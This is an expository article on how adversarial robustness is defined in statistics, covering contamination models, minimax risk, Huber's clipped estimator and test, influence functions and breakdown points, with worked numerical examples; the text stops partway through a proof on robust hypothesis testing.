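# Definitions of adversarial robustness: from corrupted samples in statistics to epsilon-balls in neural networks

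## Clean distributions, corrupted samples and how error is counted

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a statistical procedure or machine-learning model to keep giving good answers when somebody has tampered with its data. Statisticians have worked on the problem since the 1960s, when John Tukey and Peter Huber studied how estimates behave on samples that contain bad observations. In the 2010s, neural network researchers began using the term for a different problem, in which an image classifier changes its answer after an alteration too small for a person to notice. The definitions from these two lines of work mean different things, even though they look similar and often use the same letter for the size of the attack. A procedure can be robust under one definition and useless under another.

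Suppose a laboratory measures a length 100 times. The true value is 10 millimetres, and the measurements scatter around it in a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. The mean of the 100 measurements will typically miss the true value by about 0.1 millimetres. If an adversary replaces ten of the measurements with the value 1,000, the mean jumps to about 109. If the adversary uses a million instead, it jumps to about 100,009. Replacing even one measurement can make the error arbitrarily large, so statisticians say the mean has a breakdown point of zero. The breakdown point is the smallest corrupted fraction that can make the error unbounded.

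The median hardly moves. An adversary with ten replacements can do the most damage by replacing the ten smallest values with ten huge ones. The median then lands where the 60th smallest value used to be, about 0.25 above the true length. Diakonikolas and Kane (2023) prove more generally in *Introduction to Robust Statistics* that corrupting a fraction η of a sample shifts the rank of any quantile by at most η, apart from ordinary sampling error.

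### The template

To turn this comparison into a definition, one has to fix several things. The clean distribution P is the distribution the data would have come from without an adversary. The adversary A turns the clean data into corrupted data X′ and has a limited budget for doing so. A procedure T sees only X′ and returns an answer. A loss L measures how far that answer lies from the truth about P, written θ(P), which might be its mean. The quantity of interest is then the worst-case error of the best procedure, or minimax risk:

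R = inf over T of sup over P and A of E[ L( T(X′), θ(P) ) ]

In the formula, E is the average over the random draw of the data. The supremum is the largest value this average can take over all choices of clean distribution and attack, and the infimum is the smallest value of that worst case over all procedures. The procedure is fixed first, so the adversary may tailor the attack to it. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) uses this formula for one particular adversary, while *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift* (Chao and Dobriban, 2023) states it for any set of permitted pairs of clean and perturbed distributions.

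The loss compares the answer with the clean distribution, not with the one that produced the data. In the example above, the mean of the corrupted sample is a good estimate of the mean of the corrupted source, but the goal is to estimate the mean of the clean distribution.

The supremum over P also has to run over a restricted family, such as all Gaussians with standard deviation 1, because with no assumption on the clean data the minimax risk for the mean is infinite. Suppose one clean distribution always gives 0, and another gives 0 in 99% of cases and a million in the remaining 1%. Their means are 0 and 10,000, but an adversary who controls 1% of the data can make the second look exactly like the first. Replacing the million with a larger number makes the gap between the means arbitrarily large.

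There need not be a literal adversary. In their lecture notes *Robust Statistics*, Hopkins, Bahng and Zhang (2026) point out that the original motive was misspecification, where a statistician assumes that the data are Gaussian but they are only close to Gaussian. The supremum covers this case because it is taken over every deviation within the budget, malicious or not.

Within this template, definitions of robustness differ in what the adversary changes, how much of it the adversary can change, what the adversary knows, and which error counts.

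### Total variation distance and contamination

The most common budget in statistics limits how often the data may be wrong and puts no limit on how wrong. The matching distance between two distributions is the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = sup over events S of |P(S) − Q(S)|

For a fair coin and a coin that shows heads 60% of the time, the event "heads" gives the largest difference, and the distance is 0.1. An equivalent definition uses a coupling, which is a way of generating a draw X from P and a draw Y from Q together. TV(P, Q) is the smallest probability of X ≠ Y over all couplings. For the two coins, one can toss the fair coin and turn each tail into a head with probability 1/5. The result shows heads 60% of the time and differs from the original toss 10% of the time. So if the distance is η, a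 draw from Q can be generated by taking a draw from P and changing it with probability η.

Three contamination models build on this idea. In Huber (additive) contamination, the adversary mixes in draws from an arbitrary distribution Q. In subtractive contamination, the adversary removes part of the clean distribution and adds nothing. TV contamination allows both, and Diakonikolas and Kane write its result as P − ηL + ηE, where L is the part removed and E is its replacement. The table applies each model to a fair coin with a corrupted fraction of η = 0.1.

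| Model | Distribution of the data | Example on a fair coin | Possible chance of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber | (1 − η)P + ηQ, for any Q | One toss in ten, on average, comes from a two-headed coin | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Subtractive | P conditioned on an event of probability 1 − η | The adversary hides one head in five | 0.444 to 0.556 |
| TV | Any P′ with TV(P, P′) ≤ η | The adversary turns one head in five into a tail | 0.40 to 0.60 |

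A TV adversary can do everything a Huber adversary with the same η can do, and more. With η = 0.1, for example, it can make a fair coin show heads 60% of the time, which no Huber mixture can do. Subtraction is also a special case of TV contamination. For estimating a mean, it tends to be the mildest of the three, because the adversary can only remove existing values. In the laboratory example, hiding the ten smallest measurements moves the mean to about 10.2 rather than 109.

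### What the adversary knows

In all three models as just stated the adversary is oblivious. It settles on a corrupted distribution P′ before the sample exists, and the data are then independent draws from P′. An adaptive adversary looks at the sample first. For replacement attacks the two definitions are:

- Oblivious: choose P′ with TV(P, P′) ≤ η, then draw X′₁, …, X′ₙ independently from P′.
- Adaptive: draw X₁, …, Xₙ independently from P, show them to the adversary, and let it replace at most ηn of them with anything.

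The adaptive version is called strong contamination. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) describes both versions using a cost ρ(x, y) for changing a value x into y. An adaptive adversary must keep the average cost over the sample at or below 1, and an oblivious one must keep the expected cost at or below 1. Setting the cost of every change to 1/η gives the pair above. Giving some changes infinite cost produces the other models. If only deletions have finite cost, the result is subtractive contamination, in an oblivious and an adaptive form. Similarly, an adaptive Huber adversary sees the clean points and then adds ηn of its own. Some adversaries fall between oblivious and adaptive, such as the one in learning theory's malicious noise model, which sees the points generated so far but none of the later ones.

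The oblivious adversary's budget limits the expected number of changes, while the adaptive adversary's limits the actual number. With η = 0.1 and 100 tosses, an oblivious adversary changes ten tosses on average and sometimes fifteen, but an adaptive one never changes more than ten. This difference shrinks relative to the sample size as the sample grows. *Total variation, statistical models, and lower bounds* (2025), a University of Washington lecture, proves that an adaptive adversary with a slightly larger budget can imitate any oblivious one, except with a probability that falls exponentially in the sample size n.

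It is harder for an oblivious adversary to imitate an adaptive one, and Blanc and Valiant show why with a fair coin and η = 1/2. The adaptive adversary sees which side came up less often and flips those tosses, so the tosses are all heads half the time and all tails the other half. No oblivious adversary can produce this with one fixed choice of coin, because a coin that always lands heads never gives all tails, and a fair coin's tosses don't reliably agree.

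### Moving mass along a line

A budget in total variation is indifferent to distance: turning 10 into 11 costs as much as turning 10 into 1,000. Wasserstein distances count how far the data move. They treat a distribution as a quantity of sand and ask for the cheapest way to shovel it into the shape of another. In terms of couplings:

W1(P, P′) = inf over couplings of E|X − X′|

W∞(P, P′) = inf over couplings of the largest |X − X′|

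W1 is the average distance the sand has to move, and W∞ is the greatest distance any of it has to move. For example, suppose the sand is in ten equal heaps at the points 1, 2, ..., 10.

| Change | W1 | W∞ | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every heap moves by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| The heap at 10 moves to 11 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| The heap at 10 moves to 1,000 | 99 | 990 | 0.1 |

The top row shows the largest possible change in total variation, since no sand is left where it was, but most people would call it a small change. The bottom row shows a change that is small in total variation but that most people would call large.

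The choice of distance determines which problems are hard. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, observe that an adversary with a W1 budget of ε can move the mean by at most ε, so the mean, which was fragile in the laboratory example, needs no special protection against this adversary. A W∞ budget is stricter because it limits how far each point can move. It most closely resembles the epsilon-ball, the set of all inputs within a distance ε of a given one, inside which a robust classifier must not change its answer.

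### The error floor

Ordinary sampling error shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, but corruption adds an error that more data does not remove. For example, an estimate of a coin's chance of heads from clean tosses is typically off by about 0.05 after 100 tosses, 0.005 after 10,000 and 0.0005 after a million.

An adversary with a TV budget of η = 0.1 can make a coin that lands heads 40% of the time look exactly fair, and can do the same to a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. No one can then tell which coin was used, even from a billion tosses. The safest guess for the probability of heads is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.1 for either coin, and this error is called the error floor.

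According to Diakonikolas and Kane, no number of samples can reliably separate two clean distributions if their total variation distance is at most 2η under TV contamination, η/(1 − η) under Huber contamination, or η under subtractive contamination. These thresholds are essentially exact. For coins with η = 0.1, they correspond to gaps of 0.2, about 0.111 and 0.1 in the probability of heads. Any estimate of that probability risks an error of at least half the gap, which is 0.1, about 0.056 and 0.05 respectively. At η = 1/2 the first two thresholds reach 1, the maximum distance, so under those two models an adversary who controls half the data can hide the difference between a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails.

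Chen and colleagues give a lower bound for Huber contamination that is, up to constant factors, the larger of the minimax error without contamination and the modulus of continuity ω(η). The modulus is the largest loss between two permitted parameters whose distributions lie within η/(1 − η) of each other. It does not depend on the sample size n, so more data cannot reduce it. For a discrete variable with s possible values, *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (Bateni and Dalalyan, 2019) shows that the best achievable TV error is of the order √(s/n) + η. The same small corrupted fraction can therefore add less error than sampling does in a small sample and more in a large one. With 10,000 coin tosses, corruption much above 1% adds more error than chance does.

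The plain sample average reaches this rate, although it failed badly in the laboratory. The mean is fragile only when single values can be arbitrarily large, and a corrupted toss is still a head or a tail. Ten corrupted tosses in a hundred can therefore shift the share of heads by at most 0.1.

The error floor also depends on the loss. When Bateni and Dalalyan measure error by the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities, the floor rises from order η to order √η. For example, a coin that always lands heads and a coin that lands tails 1% of the time are 0.01 apart in total variation but about 0.1 apart in Hellinger distance. An adversary who controls 1% of the data can therefore cause an error about ten times larger in Hellinger distance than in total variation.

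Many theorems bound the error with high probability rather than on average, because the average can be infinite under Huber's model. The number of corrupted points in that model is random, so half or more of the sample can be corrupt. With η = 0.1 and 100 points, the chance of this is below one in 10²³. But if the parameter can be any real number, the possible error in that event has no bound, and the expected error is infinite for every estimator.

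### Notation and loose usage

Below, η is the corrupted fraction and ε is the perturbation radius, the largest distance an adversary may move a single input. Notation varies in the literature. Bateni and Dalalyan, like most statisticians, use ε for the fraction. Chao and Dobriban use it for a budget in whichever distance they are discussing, so it can be a probability or a length. Blanc and Valiant use η for the fraction and ε for the tolerance within which two algorithms count as equivalent.

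Papers also use the names of adversaries inconsistently. Hopkins and colleagues say strong contamination is "also known as Huber contamination", but their adversary sees the whole sample and replaces points, while Huber's only adds points and sees nothing. Later in the same notes, they list the additive mixture separately, as the weakest of three models. Chao and Dobriban say that TV perturbations correspond to Huber's model, which is fine for rough orders of magnitude but wrong by nearly a factor of two for the coins above. In Bateni and Dalalyan, an "oblivious" adversary fixes the outliers' joint distribution in advance but may make them depend on one another. A claim of robustness "at 0.1" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that ten measurements in a hundred are replaced arbitrarily or that all hundred are each moved by a tenth of a millimetre.

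## Robustness as the stability of an estimator

The oldest formal theory of robustness began with the problem of misspecification, where the statistician's model, usually a Gaussian, is only approximately true. An estimator is robust in this sense if it loses little accuracy when the data come from a distribution close to the model, and does not fail completely when they come from one further away.

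Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, argues that models are only approximate because people round their measurements, because they make gross errors such as misplacing a decimal point, and because the Gaussian is often itself an approximation, which statisticians justify by the theorem that sums of many small effects are nearly Gaussian. He cites a spot check of medical data in a clinic that found 8–12% gross errors, and a study of seismogram readings that found 5% certainly wrong and another 2% suspect. One industrial data set of about 3,000 points had no visible errors, but this was exceptional. He concludes that 5–10% wrong values are the rule, so the corrupted fraction of η = 0.1 in the examples here is at the upper end of what he considered ordinary.

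In 1960 John Tukey showed how much a mild departure from the Gaussian model can harm the mean. He mixed a standard Gaussian with a small share η of draws from a Gaussian three times as wide. About two thirds of these extra draws fall within three of the standard Gaussian's standard deviations from the centre, where they look unremarkable. According to Hampel, the efficiency of the mean drops to about 70% at η = 0.1, so it needs 100 measurements to match the accuracy of the best estimator with 70. If the top and bottom 6% of the sample are dropped first, the mean's efficiency stays above roughly 95% for every η up to 0.1.

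Estimates of spread are even more fragile. The average absolute deviation is 88% as efficient as the standard deviation on exactly Gaussian data, but it becomes the more efficient of the two when as little as 0.18% of the data comes from a wider distribution. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, credits Tukey with showing, at least implicitly, that robustness is a problem of stability or continuity. Tukey was concerned with "indetectable or barely detectable non-normality", since a careful analyst will notice larger departures.

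### Huber's game for a location parameter

Peter Huber turned this concern into a mathematical problem in 1964. *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (Hampel, 1992) calls his paper the founding paper of the "stability theory of statistical procedures" because it contained the first general definition of when a model is approximately valid. That definition is the Huber contamination model, (1 − η)P + ηH, where H is the adversary's contribution.

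The task is to estimate the centre of a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. Huber considered M-estimators, which are values T that solve

ψ(x₁ − T) + … + ψ(xₙ − T) = 0

The score function ψ sets how strongly a measurement pulls on the estimate T at a given distance. If ψ(x) = x, the solution is the mean. If ψ(x) is −1 for negative x and +1 for positive x, equally many measurements must lie below T as above it, so the solution is the median.

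Huber first restricted the adversary to contamination that is symmetric around the true centre. Such contamination cannot push the estimate systematically to one side, so only its scatter matters. In a large sample, the error of an M-estimator is approximately Gaussian with variance V/n, where, if the true centre is 0,

V(ψ, F) = E[ψ(X)²] / (E[ψ′(X)])²

The statistician chooses ψ to make V small and the adversary chooses H to make it large:

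inf over ψ of sup over H of V(ψ, (1 − η)Φ + ηH)

Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution and φ is its density. For the mean, V equals (1 − η) plus η times the average square of the contaminating values, so the adversary can make V arbitrarily large.

To solve the game, suppose the adversary has chosen a density f. The statistician's best reply is the maximum likelihood estimator, which has score function −f′/f and variance 1/I(f). Here I(f) = E[(f′/f)²] is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely a sample can locate the centre of f. The adversary therefore wants the density with the least Fisher information.

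The adversary can only add to the clean data, so f can never fall below (1 − η)φ. Where it adds nothing, f equals (1 − η)φ(x), and −f′/f is simply x. Where it does add something, the least informative choice is an exponential curve. (If f = u², the Fisher information is four times the integral of u′². Minimising this for a fixed total probability gives u″ = cu, and the solutions that die away are exponentials.) For an exponential tail −f′/f is a constant, k, and the two pieces join without a kink at the point where x reaches k:

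f₀(x) = (1 − η)φ(x) if |x| ≤ k

f₀(x) = (1 − η)φ(k)e^(−k(|x| − k)) if |x| > k

The corresponding score function is x clipped at k in both directions:

ψ₀(x) = max(−k, min(k, x))

The total probability under f₀ must be 1, and this fixes the threshold. The middle piece contributes (1 − η)(2Φ(k) − 1) and the two tails contribute (1 − η) · 2φ(k)/k. Setting the sum to 1 and rearranging gives

2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = η/(1 − η)

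For η = 0.1, the right side is 0.111. At k = 1.14, the left side is 0.365 − 0.254 = 0.111, so the threshold is 1.14 standard deviations. The threshold falls as contamination rises, from about 1.9 at η = 0.01 to 0.86 at η = 0.2. It grows without limit as η approaches 0, where the estimator becomes the mean, and shrinks to 0 as η approaches 1, where the estimator becomes the median.

The statistician must commit to ψ₀ before the adversary moves, so the argument also has to rule out other contamination that would do more harm than f₀. *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) does this by bounding V. Contamination adds at most ηk² to the numerator, because ψ₀ never exceeds k. The average slope in the denominator is at least (1 − η) times its clean value, because the slope is never negative. Contamination that lies entirely beyond k, as it does in f₀, reaches both limits. Neither player can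 then gain by changing strategy, so ψ₀ and f₀ form a saddle point. At η = 0.1, the worst-case V is 1.49 for ψ₀, compared with 1.94 for the median and infinity for the mean.

On clean data the clipped estimator has V = 1.08, so protection against 10% contamination raises the variance by 8%. The median has V = 1.57. In the laboratory, the clipped estimator counts a reading within 1.14 millimetres of the estimate in full and treats any reading further away as if it were exactly 1.14 millimetres away. A corrupted reading of 1,000 therefore affects the estimate no more than one of 12. The exponential tails of f₀ surprised Huber, who had expected the hardest contamination to have much heavier tails.

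The standard deviation of real data is rarely known, so statisticians combine the clipped estimator with a robust estimate of spread. In his survey, Hampel applies one version to ten measurements of the difference between two sleeping drugs, which many textbooks had copied as an example of Gaussian data. Nine of the values lie between 0 and 2.4, and the tenth is 4.6. The mean is 1.58, the median is 1.30, and a variant of Huber's estimator gives 1.38. Without the 4.6, the mean would be 1.24. All the robust estimates that Hampel tried, including several that reject outliers outright, fell between 1.24 and 1.40.

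### Worst-case bias and the median

An adversary need not contaminate the data symmetrically. If it puts all the corrupted readings on one side, the estimate converges to a wrong value, and collecting more data only reduces the variation around that value. The largest such displacement for a given η is the worst-case bias, which is that estimator's error floor.

For the median, the worst attack places all the contamination above the centre, and it doesn't matter how far above. The clean data then have to supply the entire lower half of the distribution, so the contaminated median b solves (1 − η)Φ(b) = 1/2, which gives

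b₀ = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − η)))

At η = 0.1, b₀ = Φ⁻¹(0.556), or about 0.14, so the laboratory's median would settle at 10.14 millimetres. The earlier attack moved the median by 0.25 because that adversary also removed ten low readings, whereas Huber's adversary can only add readings.

No estimator has a smaller worst-case bias. The proof starts with two clean Gaussians, one centred at 0 and the other at 2b₀. Taking the higher of the two curves at every point and multiplying it by 1 − η gives a new curve. The area under it is (1 − η) · 2Φ(b₀), which equals 1 by the definition of b₀, so the curve is a probability density. It also lies on or above (1 − η) times each Gaussian, so an adversary can produce it from either one by adding contamination. For η = 0.1, true lengths of 10 and 10.28 millimetres can therefore lead to identical data, and any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.14 millimetres for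 one of them.

The same argument gave the error floor for coins. The total variation distance between the two Gaussians is 2Φ(b₀) − 1, which equals η/(1 − η), the threshold for Huber contamination. *Short course on robust statistics* proves the result for translation-invariant estimators, whose estimate rises by *a* when every measurement rises by *a*. The proof only requires the clean distribution to be symmetric with a single peak, so the median's optimality does not depend on the distribution being Gaussian.

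The clipped estimator with k = 1.14 has a worst-case bias of 0.17, slightly more than the median's 0.14. The better choice depends on sample size, because scatter shrinks as data accumulate but bias does not. If 10% of the readings lie far to one side, the clipped estimator has the smaller mean squared error for samples of up to roughly 50 measurements, and the median has the smaller error for larger samples. Huber's symmetric game leaves out this trade-off. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, dropped the symmetry restriction and looked for estimators that minimise a combination of bias and variance.

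### Continuity and the influence function

Huber's solution relies on the convenient shape of the Gaussian and on a known η. In his 1968 doctoral thesis and later papers, Frank Hampel instead studied how an estimator responds to small changes in the distribution, much as one studies the continuity and slope of an ordinary function.

*A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971) measures small changes by the Prokhorov distance. Two distributions are within distance p if one can turn the first into the second by moving a share p of the mass anywhere and the rest by no more than p. A small distance therefore allows for a few gross errors and for rounding in every measurement. In the earlier example of ten heaps of sand, the Prokhorov distance is 0.1 whether every heap moves by 0.1, one heap moves from 10 to 11, or that heap moves from 10 to 1,000.

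An estimator is qualitatively robust at F if, for every a > 0, there is some b > 0 such that, for every distribution G within b of F and every sample size, the distribution of the estimate under G is within a of its distribution under F. Hampel proved that an estimator is qualitatively robust if it is a continuous function of the distribution of the data.

The mean is not continuous. Moving a share 1/m of the mass to the point m² changes the distribution by at most 1/m in Prokhorov distance but shifts the mean by about m. As m grows, the change in the distribution shrinks to zero while the mean shifts without bound. The median is continuous at a Gaussian, but not at a distribution with half its mass at 0 and half at 1,000, where moving a tiny amount of mass from one point to the other can move the median from 0 to 1,000.

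Continuity gives a yes or a no, and many estimators pass. To compare them, Hampel introduced the influence function, the rate at which an estimate changes as one adds a little contamination at a single point x:

IF(x; T, F) = limit as t → 0 of [T((1 − t)F + tδₓ) − T(F)] / t

Here T(F) is the value the estimator approaches on unlimited data from F, and δₓ is a distribution with all its mass at x. For the mean, the contaminated value is (1 − t)μ + tx, where μ is the clean mean. Subtracting μ and dividing by t leaves

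IF(x) = x − μ

which has no upper limit. For the median m, take a point x above it. The contaminated median solves (1 − t)F(mₜ) = 1/2, so F(mₜ) is about 1/2 + t/2 when t is small. Near m, the function F rises at a rate equal to the density f(m), so mₜ − m is about t/(2f(m)). A point below m gives the same shift in the other direction:

IF(x) = sign(x − m) / (2f(m))

For a standard Gaussian this is 1.25 on one side and −1.25 on the other. If the laboratory has 99 good readings and adds a reading of 1,000, then t = 0.01, and the formulas predict a shift of 9.9 in the mean and 0.0125 in the median.

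The influence function of an M-estimator is proportional to its score function, so clipping the score also caps the influence. For k = 1.14 the cap is 1.53. Hampel called the largest absolute influence the gross-error sensitivity, γ*. Loh (2023), in the lecture slides *Robust statistics*, states two of Hampel's optimality results. The first is that the median has the smallest γ* of any location M-estimator in a broad class. The second is that, among those with γ* no larger than a fixed limit, the one with the smallest variance on clean Gaussian data is again Huber's clipped estimator.

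Loh also links the influence function to worst-case bias, which is approximately ηγ* when η is small. The table compares this approximation with the exact values for the median of a standard Gaussian.

| Corrupted fraction η | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation ηγ* | 0.013 | 0.125 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Worst-case bias | 0.013 | 0.140 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 2.06 |

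According to a rule of thumb from a textbook by Hampel and three co-authors, reproduced in *Short course on robust statistics*, the straight-line approximation is quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable up to half of it. For the median, those limits are 0.125 and 0.25, but at 0.25 the approximation is already 27% too low.

### The breakdown point

Hampel's original breakdown point concerned distributions. David Donoho and Huber gave a simpler version for finite samples in 1983, which Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, restate as follows. For a sample x of n points and an estimator T,

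breakdown point = (1/n) × the smallest m for which sup |T(x′) − T(x)| = ∞

where the supremum runs over all samples x′ that differ from x in at most m points. The definition involves no probability, and its adversary is adaptive.

By this definition, the mean has a breakdown point of 1/n, which tends to the usually quoted value of zero as the sample grows. For the median of 100 readings, an adversary who replaces 49 cannot push the two middle values outside the range of the good readings. An adversary who replaces 50 can move one of the middle values arbitrarily far, so the breakdown point is 1/2. Some authors use the largest m that an estimator can withstand instead of the smallest that ruins it, which gives 0 for the mean and 49/100 for the median.

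No translation-invariant estimator can have a breakdown point above about 1/2. Suppose an adversary keeps three of six readings and replaces the others with copies of those three, shifted up by a large amount λ. It could instead have shifted the copies down by λ. Each corrupted sample differs from the original in at most three points, and the first is the second shifted up by λ. The two estimates must therefore differ by λ, so at least one of them is λ/2 or more from the original estimate. Since λ can be arbitrarily large, corrupting half the sample is enough to cause an unlimited error.

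Without the restriction to translation-invariant estimators, an estimator can have a breakdown point of 1 and still be badly wrong because of a single reading. Davies and Gather describe a regression estimator that truncates the ordinary least-squares estimate at −n and n, where n is the sample size. A mean can be truncated in the same way. With 100 readings, the laboratory would report the sample mean if it lies between −100 and 100, and the nearer limit otherwise. Corrupted readings can't make the error of this estimate arbitrarily large, so its breakdown point is 1. As the sample grows, the limits move outward, and on clean data the estimate approaches the true value. But if one reading is a million, the laboratory reports 100 millimetres for an object 10 millimetres long.

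### How large the error is before breakdown

The influence function describes how an infinitesimal amount of contamination affects an estimator, worst-case bias describes the effect of a fixed amount, and the breakdown point is the largest amount the estimator can tolerate. An estimator can do well by one measure and badly by another, as the following table shows for clean Gaussian data with standard deviation 1. The trimmed mean in the table drops the top and bottom 5% of the sample and averages the rest.

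| Estimator | V on clean data | Gross-error sensitivity γ* | Worst-case bias at η = 0.1 | Breakdown point in large samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | ∞ | ∞ | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, 5% each side | 1.03 | 1.83 | ∞ | 0.05 |
| Clipped at k = 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Clipped at k = 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 11.1 | 0.5 |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.25 | 0.14 | 0.5 |

A trimmed mean that discards the highest and lowest 5% of the data has a small gross-error sensitivity and handles one or two bad readings in a hundred well. But an adversary who places 10% of the data far out on one side can move it arbitrarily far, because trimming removes only half of those points.

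In *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, Huber (1984) proved that every M-estimator with a symmetric loss and a bounded, nondecreasing score function has a breakdown point of 1/2, whatever the clipping threshold. The estimator clipped at 100 therefore has the same breakdown point as the median, but at η = 0.1 its error can be about 80 times the median's.

Even the median can have large errors well before it breaks down. Suppose 51 of 101 readings are 0 and the other 50 are 1,000. Changing a single 0 to 1,000 moves the median from 0 to 1,000. The breakdown point for this sample is still 51/101, because the median cannot leave the range from 0 to 1,000 until the adversary controls more than half the readings.

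These cases support Loh's objection that the breakdown point is "a very rough notion" and has nothing to do with the distribution of the data. It gives the level of contamination at which the error becomes infinite, but not the size of the error below that level. Worst-case bias gives both. For the median of a Gaussian, the curve of worst-case bias against η has slope γ* at zero, its height at each η is the largest error that this much contamination can cause, and it goes to infinity at the breakdown point.

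Getting this extra information requires a clean distribution to calculate the curve and a value for η to read a number from it, while the finite-sample breakdown point requires only the sample and the estimator. Davies and Gather defend the breakdown point's reliance on infinity for a similar reason. They argue that replacing infinity with a large number would destroy the definition's simplicity, and that for the mean and the median the limit does reflect their behavior in finite samples.

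Huber came to think that people had taken the breakdown point too seriously, and he partly blamed his 1983 paper with Donoho. In his 2002 article on Tukey, he wrote that uncritically insisting on a breakdown point close to 50% is just as foolish as uncritically using a procedure whose breakdown point is below 5%.

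## Robustness as error in telling two distributions apart

Worst-case bias and the breakdown point describe estimates, which can be wrong by any amount. When a problem has only two possible answers, the natural measure of damage is the probability of picking the wrong one. Huber (1965) studied this case in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, a year after his paper on location, starting from how to test hypotheses about the mean of a contaminated Gaussian.

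The clean distribution is either p or q, and the statistician knows both. The adversary may replace p with any distribution P in its contamination set 𝒫, which holds everything that the contamination model allows it to make out of p. It may likewise replace q with any Q in a set 𝒬. The statistician then receives n independent draws and applies a test φ, a rule that picks p or q. The error of the test is the sum of its two worst-case error probabilities:

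e(φ) = sup over P in 𝒫 of P(φ picks q) + sup over Q in 𝒬 of Q(φ picks p)

A test that ignores the data and always picks p has an error of 1, since it is never wrong in the first case and always wrong in the second. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) defines the sample complexity as the smallest n for which some test brings e(φ) down to 1/10. The 1/10 is arbitrary, and a stricter target δ multiplies the number of samples by a factor of order log(1/δ).

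### How one observation can decide the outcome

Without an adversary, the best test is the likelihood ratio test. It computes the ratio r(x) = p(x)/q(x) for each observation x, multiplies the n ratios, and picks p if the product is large enough. Adding the logarithms of the ratios gives the same test and is usually easier.

Suppose the laboratory has 100 readings of one of two rods, which are 10 millimetres (p) and 11 millimetres (q) long. With a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, the logarithm of the ratio for a reading x is 10.5 − x. The laboratory adds these up and picks the shorter rod if the total is positive. Clean readings of the shorter rod add 0.5 each on average, so 100 of them total about 50, give or take 10. But a single corrupted reading of 1,000 adds −989.5, so the laboratory picks the longer rod even though the other 99 readings favour the shorter one.

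An outcome that is impossible under one of the hypotheses does even more damage, because its likelihood ratio is 0 or infinity and no amount of other data can outweigh it. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests* (2024) traces the same weakness to a single factor in the product in Abraham Wald's sequential version of the test, where the statistician collects one observation at a time. Even without an extreme outlier, a standard test's performance can fall quickly when the true distribution departs only moderately from the assumed one, according to *Robust hypothesis testing with a relative entropy tolerance* (2007).

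### Huber's clipped test

Huber proposed to limit each factor. His test replaces r(x) with

s(x) = max(c′, min(c″, r(x)))

for two thresholds c′ < 1 < c″, and then multiplies the clipped ratios as before. He proved that for Huber and TV contamination the right thresholds make this test minimax, so no other test has a smaller worst-case error.

For the two rods and Huber contamination with η = 0.1, the thresholds limit the logarithm of each ratio to between −0.62 and 0.62. A reading above 11.12 millimetres counts as 11.12, and one below 9.88 counts as 9.88. The 99 good readings of the shorter rod now contribute a total of about 22 instead of 50, because clipping also discards some of their evidence. The reading of 1,000 subtracts only 0.62 from that total.

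The thresholds come from the least favourable pair, the distributions p* in 𝒫 and q* in 𝒬 that are hardest to tell apart. To construct this pair, we divide the outcomes into a low region L where r(x) < c′, a high region H where r(x) > c″, and a middle region between them. An outcome in H is strong evidence for p, so the adversary wants to make it rarer under p or more common under q. The contamination model determines which of these the adversary can do.

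| Model | p* in H | q* in H | Equation for c″ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber | (1 − η)p | (1 − η)p/c″ | p(H)/c″ − q(H) = η/(1 − η) |
| TV | c″(p + q)/(1 + c″) | (p + q)/(1 + c″) | (p(H) − c″q(H))/(1 + c″) = η |
| Subtractive | c″q/(1 − η) | q/(1 − η) | p(H) − c″q(H) = η |

In L the formulas are the same with p and q exchanged and c″ replaced by 1/c′. In the middle region the adversary multiplies both distributions by the same factor (1 − η, 1 or 1/(1 − η) respectively), which leaves their ratio unchanged. The equations for the thresholds ensure that the probabilities add up to 1 and that the adversary uses its whole budget.

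In every row, p*/q* equals c″ throughout H, so the ordinary likelihood ratio test between p* and q* is the same as the clipped test between p and q.

Huber found the first two pairs in 1965, and Vallinayagam and colleagues added the subtractive pair more than sixty years later. Unlike the others, this pair has a special case, in which p gives a probability above η to outcomes that are impossible under q. The adversary then cannot delete all of these outcomes from p or add any to q, so no finite c″ solves the equation, and the test still correctly treats one such outcome as proof of p.

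### From one observation to many

The remaining step is to show that p* and q* are the adversary's best choices, first for one observation and then for n. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove this for subtraction with the method Huber used for his two models. The argument is shortest for Huber contamination.

The test wrongly picks q when the clipped ratio s is low, so the adversary wants to make low values as likely as possible. Take any level t above c′ and up to c″. The outcomes with s(x) ≥ t all lie in the middle or high region, where p* equals (1 − η)p. A Huber adversary can only add to the clean distribution, so every P in 𝒫 gives these outcomes at least (1 − η) times their clean probability. Therefore

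P(s(X) ≥ t) ≥ p*(s(X) ≥ t)

For any other t, both sides are 1 or both are 0. So p* makes low values of s as likely as the budget allows, for every t at once. Under subtraction, the adversary can raise an event's probability by a factor of at most 1/(1 − η), and p* raises the probability of every event {s(X) < t} by that factor. Under TV contamination, the adversary can raise an event's probability by at most η, and p* reaches this limit by moving a mass of η from H to L.

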